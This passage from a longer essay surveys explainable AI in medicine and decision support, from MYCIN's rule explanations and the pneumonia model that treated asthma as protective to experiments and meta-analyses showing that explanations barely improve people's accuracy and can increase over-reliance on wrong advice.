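The team drew evidence on explanations from a survey of 146 physicians, reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981). Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a sample of the medical school's faculty and affiliated local doctors, 41% of whom replied. The physicians rated 15 statements about what an advice program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to 2. The ability to explain its decisions to physicians ranked first, with an average of 1.42. Being portable and available at any time averaged 1.14, and never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, second from bottom.

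Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. The survey results do not quite support this. A doctor who does not require that a program never be wrong may still care more about its accuracy than about its explanations. No one surveyed had to choose between an accurate program that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did.

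The sample also came from around one university, and more than half had signed up to learn about medical computing. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect very different results nationally, but admitted they could not be certain. A larger problem is that the doctors were describing a program they would like to have. People can sincerely want explanations and then ignore them or believe them too readily, so later researchers ran experiments on what users do with explanations.

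### Rules without their reasons

MYCIN could show a doctor which rule it had used, but not why anyone should believe the rule. Clancey noticed this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach students. One of his examples in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* is a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. Without that reason, a doctor can obey or distrust the rule but can't judge when to break it, for instance if a child might die without the drug.

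In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey explains how narrow MYCIN's WHY was. The program treated it as a request for the rule that needed a piece of information and the goal that the rule served. Davis had pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer any other kind of why. It had no justifications for its rules and no account of its overall plan, such as why it took up one question before another.

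The lack of justifications also caused problems for the specialists. Davis reports that they occasionally found an old rule that seemed to make very little sense, and could not tell why someone had added it. TEIRESIAS therefore required anyone adding a rule to give a reason. In the session above, the recorded reason is that MYCIN had failed to work out the category, so it wrongly applied Rule 184. This explains what prompted the rule, but not why this family of bacteria is a likely cause of a blood infection that entered through the gut.

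The certainty factors also hid reasons. *Pseudomonas* often kills patients with burns and resists most common antibiotics, so the people who wrote the rules gave it extra weight to make sure that MYCIN considered treating it. MYCIN's answer to WHY reported the rule accurately but could still mislead, because a doctor would have read the certainty factor as the strength of the evidence, when part of it reflected the danger of missing the organism.

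William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to keep the reasons in the program. His XPLAIN system, described in 1983, advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses only slightly above the useful one. Swartout wrote down medical facts and general principles of treatment, and a second program combined them into the advice program and recorded each step. The system could then explain that it reduced the dose for a patient with high calcium because both calcium and digitalis make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms.

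That is a much better answer than a rule number, but it requires somebody to write down the medical theory as well as the advice, and often there isn't much theory. Davis thought that programs like MYCIN would be most useful in fields without unifying laws, where experts rely on accumulated experience. An expert in such a field may be confident in a rule without having a deeper reason for it.

### Why doctors never used it

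No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely to treat patients, because the team decided not to introduce it. Doctors never had the chance to accept or reject it, so its lack of use doesn't show that they distrusted it. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, says the program was likely to be unacceptable "for mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its decisions.

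To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long list of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most physicians also seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers wanted to work on something new. By late 1978 they had stopped developing MYCIN, and new antibiotics soon made its knowledge out of date.

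So MYCIN's fate is not evidence that lack of trust keeps such programs out of hospitals, or that explanations get them accepted. The team had been convinced that explanations were crucial to acceptance, but they recognised that proving it would require controlled studies in a clinic, which they never ran with MYCIN.

Its successor, ONCOCIN, did reach a clinic. From May 1981, doctors at Stanford used it on a limited scale to plan chemotherapy. The screen showed a short justification for each recommended dose, but the designers put at least as much effort into convenience. ONCOCIN replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in, and a session lasted five to seven minutes. Doctors found it more attractive once it could print visit notes that they would otherwise have had to dictate. Nobody separated the effect of the explanations from that of the printed notes, but the experience suggests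 that a program can be sound and give good explanations and still fail because it wastes people's time.

### What learned models gave up

In many fields, models that learn from data have since replaced hand-written rules. An engineer can log every calculation in a neural network, much as MYCIN logged every rule. But the log consists of arithmetic on numbers that nobody chose individually, and a single number usually doesn't correspond to any medical claim that a doctor could accept or dispute.

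TEIRESIAS depended on being able to show an expert one rule and ask whether it was correct. Davis stated that this assumed experts could understand the program's behaviour in terms of its rules and express their own knowledge in the same form. Without such rules, an expert can still say that an answer is wrong, but may be unable to identify the cause or correct it in one place.

Learned models can do things that nobody knows how to write rules for. In 1979, Davis thought his approach would not suit much of speech understanding or scene recognition. He also noted that a program that learns from examples can, at least in theory, discover things its author does not know, whereas his own method required an expert who could say exactly what the program should learn. If a model has discovered something its author does not know, the author cannot simply read out its reasons.

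## The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Bruce Buchanan and Greg Cooper, who had both worked on MYCIN, took part. Unlike MYCIN, which used experts' rules, these models learned from patients' records. One of them learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong and applies a newer kind of model, which people can read and edit, to the project's data.

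The goal of the project was to help hospitals decide which patients to admit. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. This saves money and is safer for the low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

### How asthma came to look protective

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Such models are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. On one of the project's datasets, the neural networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature a fixed weight, scored 0.77.

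Another method learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one of them linked a history of asthma to lower risk.

The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that relied on this pattern when deciding whom to admit would have sent some asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept the earlier ones alive.

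This is a form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but won't when the model is put to use. A purer example is a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. Unlike the scanner, asthma does matter to a patient with pneumonia, but the model got the direction of its effect wrong for the decision the hospital had to make.

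### Why good test scores could not reveal the fault

Researchers normally test a model on patients they kept out of its training. Caruana and colleagues used 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. But the asthmatic patients in the test group had gone to intensive care too, so testing the model on them would not have exposed the error.

Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that puts their risk at 5% would score perfectly on the test, while one that gives the 25% figure the hospital needs would look badly wrong. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

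In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95, and asked whether it was safe to use. He said it would not be safe until a human expert could understand and edit it.

The original team chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew several ways to deal with asthma in a network, such as leaving out the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about similar faults they had not found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned to send them home.

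Nobody seems to have checked whether the networks had learned the asthma pattern. Caruana and colleagues are certain they had, because the less accurate rule learner had found it. That is a reasonable inference, but the team rejected the networks because of faults they might contain, without having seen any.

### A sum of curves

Logistic regression is easy to read, but it can only draw straight lines: each extra year of age adds the same amount to the risk score. The project's medical experts got around this by dividing age into ten ranges by hand. A generalised additive model instead learns a curve for each feature from the data. Caruana and colleagues used a version that also includes some pairs of features:

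$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The baseline $\beta_0$ is the same for every patient. Each $f_j$ is the curve for one feature, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ is a grid of values for a pair of features. The model converts a total score $s$ to a probability by calculating $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

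The training program first fits the single curves. It then ranks all possible pairs of features by how much each would reduce the remaining errors, and keeps the best few. The 46 features form 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model used ten of them, for a total of 56 charts. One pair was age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest, a pattern that separate curves for age and cancer cannot represent.

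Each chart averages zero over the training patients, so a value above zero means that the feature raises a patient's risk, and deleting a chart does not bias the predictions as a whole.

The additive model scored 0.858 on the test patients, compared with 0.846 for random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the project's networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset, so they would have scored about the same as the additive model.

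### One patient in numbers

Consider a woman of 82 with asthma and pneumonia. About one patient in ten died, which corresponds to a baseline of about −2.20. The age curve gives +0.20 at 82. Suppose that her other features cancel out, and that the asthma chart gives −0.40. (The asthma values here are invented, while those for the baseline and age come from Caruana and colleagues.)

| | As learned | Asthma chart deleted | Asthma chart redrawn |
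|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score | −2.40 | −2.00 | −1.60 |
| Predicted risk of death | 8.3% | 11.9% | 16.8% |

If the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 10%, the model as learned sends her home, and either edit gets her a bed.

The fault is easy to see because one chart shows the whole effect of asthma on the model's prediction. The chart has only two values, one for patients with asthma and one for those without, and the value for asthma is negative when it should be positive. It lowers the predicted odds of death by the same proportion for every asthmatic patient, whatever their age or temperature. A neural network mixes the asthma input with all the others at the first step, so a doctor would have no single number to object to.

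However, the chart does not show why asthma appears protective. Someone had to know that asthma is dangerous to find the result surprising, and then know about the intensive care these patients received to explain it. MYCIN's rules had the same limitation.

### Editing the charts

Deleting the asthma chart is safer than retraining the model without the asthma feature, because wheezing was also among the 46 features and a retrained model might have used it as a stand-in for asthma. Even after the deletion, the charts for related features may contain part of the pattern.

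*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for making such edits by hand and applies it to a pneumonia model. The edit gives asthmatic patients an average risk, which the paper calls conservative because their true risk may well be higher. The tool was also used to smooth a 4.89% jump in the predicted likelihood of death between ages 86 and 87. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) instead suggests adding a missing feature that is closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the risk. But if the new feature records how intensively the hospital treated each patient, someone has to decide what to enter for a patient who hasn't been admitted yet.

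None of these repairs has been shown to work better on new cases, as Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup repair was. Testing that would require records of asthmatic patients who stayed at home, and the hospitals had good reason not to send such patients home. A correct edit might even lower the score on the existing test patients. Both the case for the edit and the choice between 0 and +0.40 rest on medical knowledge.

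Caruana and colleagues also used the charts to find problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because patients with these histories also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate chart was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the data contained no patients in that range. Whoever prepared the records had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0.

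This is good evidence that reading a model can reveal faults that ordinary testing misses, although the two newly suspected faults were not confirmed. Other oddities are harder to judge. The jump in risk at about age 86 might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the data, and the chart would look the same in both cases.

Additive models also get harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second one, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They looked at the six terms that most raised the risk for each of three patients, rather than trying to go through every term. That is a sensible way to understand a prediction, but a dangerous term that lowers a patient's predicted risk, as asthma did, would not appear on such a list.

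### Snow, hospital tags and blurred backgrounds

Images are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so a curve for it wouldn't be useful. To learn what an image model relies on, people usually need a feature attribution made afterwards, like those in the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues.

The students in that experiment had some advantages. They had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, and the shortcut was snow, which is easy to see and name. Nearly half had already suggested snow, among other guesses, before they saw any explanation.

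Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a test closer to the pneumonia problem. They asked online workers to choose between two versions of their program for sorting messages about Christianity and atheism. One was the faulty original, and the other was trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words. The cleaned version scored lower on messages from the original collection (88.6% against 94.0%) but higher on outside web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). The ordinary test score therefore favoured the worse program, but workers who saw explanations were good at picking the better one. Again, the clues were words that looked out of place to anyone who knew a little about religion.

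In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations reveal a model's shortcut to people who do not know what to look for. They trained image models to rely on one of three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model used its shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the model had put in other classes, and counted the model as faulty only if more than 85% of those images moved into the shortcut's class.

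When an image contained the tag, attribution maps tended to highlight it for both the faulty model and the sound model, which did not use it. An engineer therefore could not conclude much from a highlighted tag. The methods worked poorly on the blur even when the researchers knew it was there.

The problem is harder for an engineer if she is only looking at images without the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from sound and faulty models on such images and concluded that the maps did not reveal the fault. Their figures are a little less clear, because on X-rays for judging the age of a child's bones, three of the four attribution methods gave maps that were only weakly similar between the two models. But this difference would not help an engineer much, because she has only one model and no sound copy to compare it with.

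They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some got a warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
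| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues rightly stress that nobody without a warning clearly rejected the faulty model, and that with a warning only the concept scores led people to reject it, but "ineffective" seems slightly too strong. Without a warning, maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound one's at 4, a small change in the right direction. But such coarse medians are weak evidence, since people who had a warning and saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

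*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown. It concludes, more hopefully, that some kinds may be effective at detecting the shortcut. All of these experiments used models that were small by the standards of 2026.

In the pneumonia case, the doctors did not know in advance that asthma was the problem, but it appeared by name in the model's list of factors, and they knew it should raise a patient's predicted risk. An image model can rely on a feature such as a blurred background, which does not appear in any list the doctors could check.

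### Professionals who explained away the evidence

A readable model is useful only if its readers are suspicious enough of it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had an additive model with its charts, and the other five had a different model with SHAP, a popular feature-attribution tool.

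The researchers had arranged for six common problems to come up. In one, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, which produced a spike in the age chart at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One participant, looking at the spike in an additive model, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." One person spotted another problem, which was that the data had three names for the same kind of government job. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

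The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, they scrambled the feature names in the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds thought it was ready. Every group saw charts, so the survey cannot show that charts made people more willing to use the model.

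The additive model still did better than SHAP. Its users read the charts more accurately, and when the charts made no sense, they had less confidence in the model than SHAP users did. People with more machine learning experience were also less willing to deploy the model.

In *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), Kaur told MIT Technology Review that she was surprised to see people invent stories to justify oddities in the data. A doctor who trusted the pneumonia model might similarly have decided that asthmatic patients survive because they are used to managing their breathing. Asthma is so clearly dangerous that the original team did not accept such an explanation, but the jump at 86 is much easier to explain away.

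### Letting users correct the model

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues had people with little or no programming experience correct a model. Their program, EluciDebug, sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders using a method called naive Bayes. The logarithm of each folder's score is also a sum, with one term for each word in the message and one for the folder's size.

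Users could see which words counted towards each prediction. They could also add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down to change how strongly a word pointed to one sport. Raising a bar had the same effect as if the word had appeared more often in that folder.

The program started with ten labelled messages, and 77 people had 30 minutes each to improve it. Forty had the explanations and the bars, while the other 37 could only label more messages. Kulesza and colleagues scored the resulting programs with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The programs averaged 0.85 for the people with explanations and 0.77 for the others. The people with explanations also understood the program better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it worked, compared with 10.4. But most people in both groups never grasped that the size of the folders mattered, although the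 explanation included a chart of it.

People who could only label messages labelled 182 on average, compared with 47 for those who were given explanations. When the researchers later retrained every program on all the words in the labelled messages, ignoring the changes people had made to words by hand, the group without explanations scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.87. So explanations made each correction more useful, but the many extra labelled messages helped more.

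The experiment also gave people the explanations and the bars together, so its results can't separate the effect of knowing the reasons from the effect of having a better tool. Explanations and a way to correct the model may belong together anyway. *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020) found that people were frustrated when they saw a weaker model's reasoning but couldn't correct it.

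More data would not have helped with asthma. A new message about hockey comes with the right label, but each new asthmatic patient who survives after intensive care reinforces the model's false conclusion that asthma is protective. A person who can see the model's asthma term and change it can correct the error.

### Readable models or tested ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that people can read from the start. She objects to explaining a black box afterwards because, as Kaur and colleagues summarise her argument, the explanation may not faithfully represent what the model does. An additive model avoids this problem because its charts are the model, so changing a chart changes the predictions.

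The pneumonia case partly supports her. The readable model lost no accuracy on the data that Caruana and colleagues used, but neural networks had outperformed logistic regression by only about 0.02 on that dataset. On the project's other dataset, the difference was 0.09. Caruana and colleagues do not report an additive model for that dataset, so this case does not show how much accuracy a readable model would have lost there.

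For images and text, a readable model may not be available. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve people's working understanding of a black box and make teams of doctors and machines more accurate. MIT Technology Review describes a compromise in which developers train a readable model first, use it to find errors in the data, and then train a black box on the corrected data. The pneumonia team did something like the first half of this when they found the asthma pattern through the rule learner. They stopped there because they thought a more accurate network might have learned dangerous patterns that the rules had missed.

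The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for years without knowing how they worked, while some treatments with a convincing theory behind them turned out to be wrong, as *The Deception of Certainty* recounts. He writes that decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". In his view, rigorous testing is often a better guide than an explanation.

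His critics doubt the comparison with drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out the objection that a drug's measured effect usually carries over to other patients, but a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* adds that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how they can go wrong.

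The asthma fault is not a direct counterexample to London, because a good score on old records is not rigorous testing in his sense. Those records show how patients fared when doctors decided their treatment. The right test would be a trial in which the model's advice decided who went home. Running the model alongside the doctors without using its advice would not reveal the fault, because they would still send asthmatic patients to intensive care.

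Such a trial could have exposed the fault, but only by sending asthmatic patients home and seeing how many became seriously ill. Reading one rule was a much better way to find it, so Rudin has the stronger argument before a trial. London's argument becomes more important once the model has been edited, because the edited model also contains an untested guess about asthma. A cautious trial might send patients home only if a doctor agreed with the model. The asthmatic patients would then be safe in hospital, but the researchers would still not know how much risk the model should assign them.

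## Experiments on whether explanations improve trust

The physicians in MYCIN's survey said they wanted explanations, and some of the data scientists who studied charts of a model invented stories to justify what they saw. Neither result shows how people make decisions when they get a mix of good and bad advice. Researchers study this with controlled experiments in which a computer advises everyone but gives reasons only to some people, chosen at random.

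The results are easy to misread, because an explanation can raise people's scores just by making them more obedient.

### Agreeing more or judging better

Suppose a program gives 100 pieces of yes-or-no advice, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, people accept 70% of both the right and the wrong advice. A persuasive explanation might raise acceptance to 90% for both. An informative one might lead people to accept 80% of the right advice but only 50% of the wrong advice.

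| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 62 | 74 | 74 |
| Correct decisions if only 50 pieces of advice were right | 50 | 50 | 65 |

The persuasive and informative explanations both raise the score from 62 to 74, but only the informative one helps people tell good advice from bad. If the program got worse and only half of its advice were right, people with the persuasive explanation would do no better than people with none.

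In general, let $p$ be the share of advice that is right, $a$ the share of right advice that people accept and $b$ the share of wrong advice that they accept. The share of correct decisions is

$$pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

If an explanation raises both $a$ and $b$ by the same amount $d$, this share changes by $(2p-1)d$, which is positive whenever the program is right more than half the time. A better test is the gap between $a$ and $b$, which is zero in the first two columns of the table and 30 percentage points in the third.

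### An imagined defeat in court

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some people got an explanation of how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the press release about the study, gives these average answers on seven-point scales:

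| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The rise of 1.4 points in cognitive trust is large, but the headline's claim that people trust such decisions once they get an explanation goes too far. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, cognitive trust ended barely above the midpoint of 4, and affective trust stayed below it. On average, people still leaned towards appealing.

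The two kinds of explanation had nearly the same effect on appeals. That is odd if people were using them to judge the ruling, because a general account of how an AI works barely helps a losing party decide whether the court got their case right. The researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel that the process is fair, and above all that the court respects them. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. That figure is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers assigned explanations to people but could not assign feelings of respect.

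Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose that courts make 100 unfavourable rulings, 20 of them wrong, and that 60% of the losing parties appeal. Then 12 of the wrong rulings get a second look. If explanations cut the appeal rate to 45% for everyone, only nine do. The courts also avoid 12 appeals against correct rulings, which saves everyone time and money, but three people who would have had a chance of overturning a wrong ruling now live with it. (These rates are invented, since nobody can convert an answer on a seven-point scale into a probability of appealing.)

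The press release does not mention whether the imagined ruling was right or wrong, so its figures cannot show whether explanations discouraged people from making justified appeals. It also does not mention a group that received an empty or false explanation. If respect matters most, a polite but false explanation might have worked just as well. The sub-postmasters needed to be able to challenge Horizon's figures, and feeling more comfortable with those figures would have harmed them.

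Respect is a reason to give explanations whether or not they make trust more accurate. A court, for example, owes the losing party respectful treatment even when its ruling is correct, and explaining the ruling is one way to provide it.

Other research suggests that perceptions of fairness depend on much besides reasons. In two experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* found that people regarded human judges as fairer than AI judges. A hearing and more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap, but beliefs about accuracy mattered more than a hearing did. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer varied how transparent an AI was about allocating resources and whether its decision was favourable. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of both trust and perceived fairness. The Dublin study could not detect this effect because everyone in it lost.

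Evaluations of real systems are not much help yet. The Nuffield Foundation's literature review *AI and justice* (2026) concludes that they cover efficiency and task performance well but under-represent fairness and whether people understand what is happening to them.

### A weak link across 90 studies

A single experiment can be a fluke, so researchers also pool the results of many in a meta-analysis. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results. They found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it.

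A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. Here that is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so differences in explainability go with about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in their summary and "weak" in their analysis, and "weak" is correct by the conventional cut-offs they use.

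The results also varied across studies, and chance does not explain about 78% of that variation (the $I^2$ statistic). The estimated spread of the true correlations implies that most of them lie between 0 and 0.4. Explanations may therefore be associated with noticeably more trust in some settings and with no additional trust in others.

In one project that Atf and Lewis describe, residents of a Vienna district helped create a tool that estimated the carbon footprint of their travel. They appreciated the detailed account of how the tool calculated its figures, but this explanation had little effect on whether they intended to use it. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company.

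The bigger limitation is that the pooled correlation does not account for whether the systems deserved the trust, which most of the studies measured with questionnaires. A correlation of 0.8 would not have been a better result if half of the extra trust had gone to bad advice. Atf and Lewis recognise this problem and argue that designers should make systems trustworthy instead of trying to raise trust directly.

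### A small gain in accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 experimental studies from 27 articles. The studies measured how many decisions people got right in tasks where each decision was either correct or incorrect. The meta-analysis makes two comparisons that are easy to confuse.

People who got AI advice with explanations did better than people who got no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but that difference includes the benefit of the advice itself. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got the same kind of advice without explanations.

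To compare experiments with different tasks, Haag divided each difference in average scores by the spread of scores among individuals:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average with explanations} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If people answer 100 questions and their scores have a standard deviation of 10, a gain of 0.52 is about five more correct answers, and a gain of 0.09 is about one. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person with advice alone about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

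Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether researchers had assigned people to groups properly and whether they might have reported only selected results.

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to AI advice (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Explanations looked more beneficial in weaker studies. The result for the low-risk studies has a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.14, which makes a large average benefit unlikely but does not prove that explanations are useless. When Haag left out only the high-risk studies, the pooled gain was 0.07 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

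The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. Feature attributions gave a gain of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but chance could easily produce differences of this size. Haag thinks the fit between explanation and task matters more. For example, thinking through what would have changed an answer may help someone who is trying to learn but slow down someone who has to sort messages quickly.

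Accuracy is a better measure than a trust questionnaire, but it has the weakness shown in the first table. A gain of 0.09 could mean that people judged advice slightly better, or that they followed it slightly more often and it was mostly right. An average of zero could also hide a real effect, if explanations led people to accept more right advice and more wrong advice and the two cancelled out. Haag notes that accuracy also doesn't measure how long people took, how hard they had to think or what they learned over time. His analysis excluded experiments that gave explanations only after a task, to help with the next one, although explanations might help most there.

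### Why reasons can make people follow wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations had improved results only in experiments where the AI alone did better than both people working without it and people working with its help. People in that situation do best by accepting all of the AI's answers, so anything that makes them accept more of its answers will look like an improvement.

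They therefore tested AI systems that were about as accurate as their participants. People decided whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from an American law school admission test. Help from the AI made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not raise their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

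One reason is that an explanation usually gives evidence for only one answer. For example, a beer review might praise the smell and complain about the taste. A program can highlight the praise if it labels the review positive, or the complaint if it labels the review negative. Either explanation may be faithful and look reasonable, even though one of the labels is wrong. A reader who sees only the evidence for the program's answer has to come up with the opposing case without help.

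*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether a conversation would help more than a static explanation. In the experiment, 306 people each judged ten loan applications using 11 facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. They decided on their own first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time.

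A control group got only the advice. Another group got a dashboard with five explanation tools, including feature scores, a counterfactual and a way to alter the application and see the AI's new advice. Two groups got the same tools through a scripted chatbot, and in one of these groups the chatbot also referred back to the facts the user had considered most important. The last group could type any question to a chatbot that used GPT-4, a large language model, to choose among the tools and put their results into words.

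The acceptance rates in this table follow from He and colleagues' averages for agreement and accuracy, taking the AI to be right on seven of the ten applications:

| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 76% | 70% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chatbot | 90% | 87% | 67% | 52 |
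| Scripted chatbot using the person's own reasons | 85% | 85% | 64% | 45 |
| Language model chatbot | 87% | 93% | 63% | 62 |

This pattern looks very much like the persuasive explanation in the first table. People with explanations accepted more advice, both right and wrong, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. The group with the language model took almost three times as long as the control group and scored about the same. On average, every group would have scored higher, at 70%, by accepting all the advice without reading anything.

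He and colleagues also looked at cases where a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. People kept their answer 57% of the time in the control group, 29% with the dashboard, and 11% with the language model. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the AI was wrong on only about three applications and a person's first answer was not always right on those, but the drop from 57% to 11% is too large to dismiss.

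He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something in more detail than they do. This has some support, since people who thought they understood the system better tended to over-rely on it more. The researchers also asked participants which three facts had mattered most to their decisions, and compared the answers with the AI's ranking. The group with the language model matched the ranking worst, even though it had spent the longest on the task.

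However, the experiment did not test this mechanism directly. After an hour of loan applications, some people may have gone along with the AI because they were tired. Fluent text may also persuade people without giving them a sense of understanding. The remedy depends on the cause, since tired people need a shorter task, while people with an illusion of understanding need something to show them what they don't understand. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a better one might warn people about doubtful advice or make that advice more convincing.

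Explanations also change which facts people pay attention to. Haag cites an investment experiment in which seeing the AI's reasons changed how people weighed the information, sometimes for the worse. Someone who learns that a loan model relies heavily on credit history may give credit history more weight too, and then be less likely to catch the model's mistakes about applicants with a short history.

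### Advice that is cheap to check

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments used the wrong kind. The reasons in the loan task describe what the AI did but don't show whether the applicant will repay. A chart showing that income counted in the applicant's favour may be accurate, but it looks much the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

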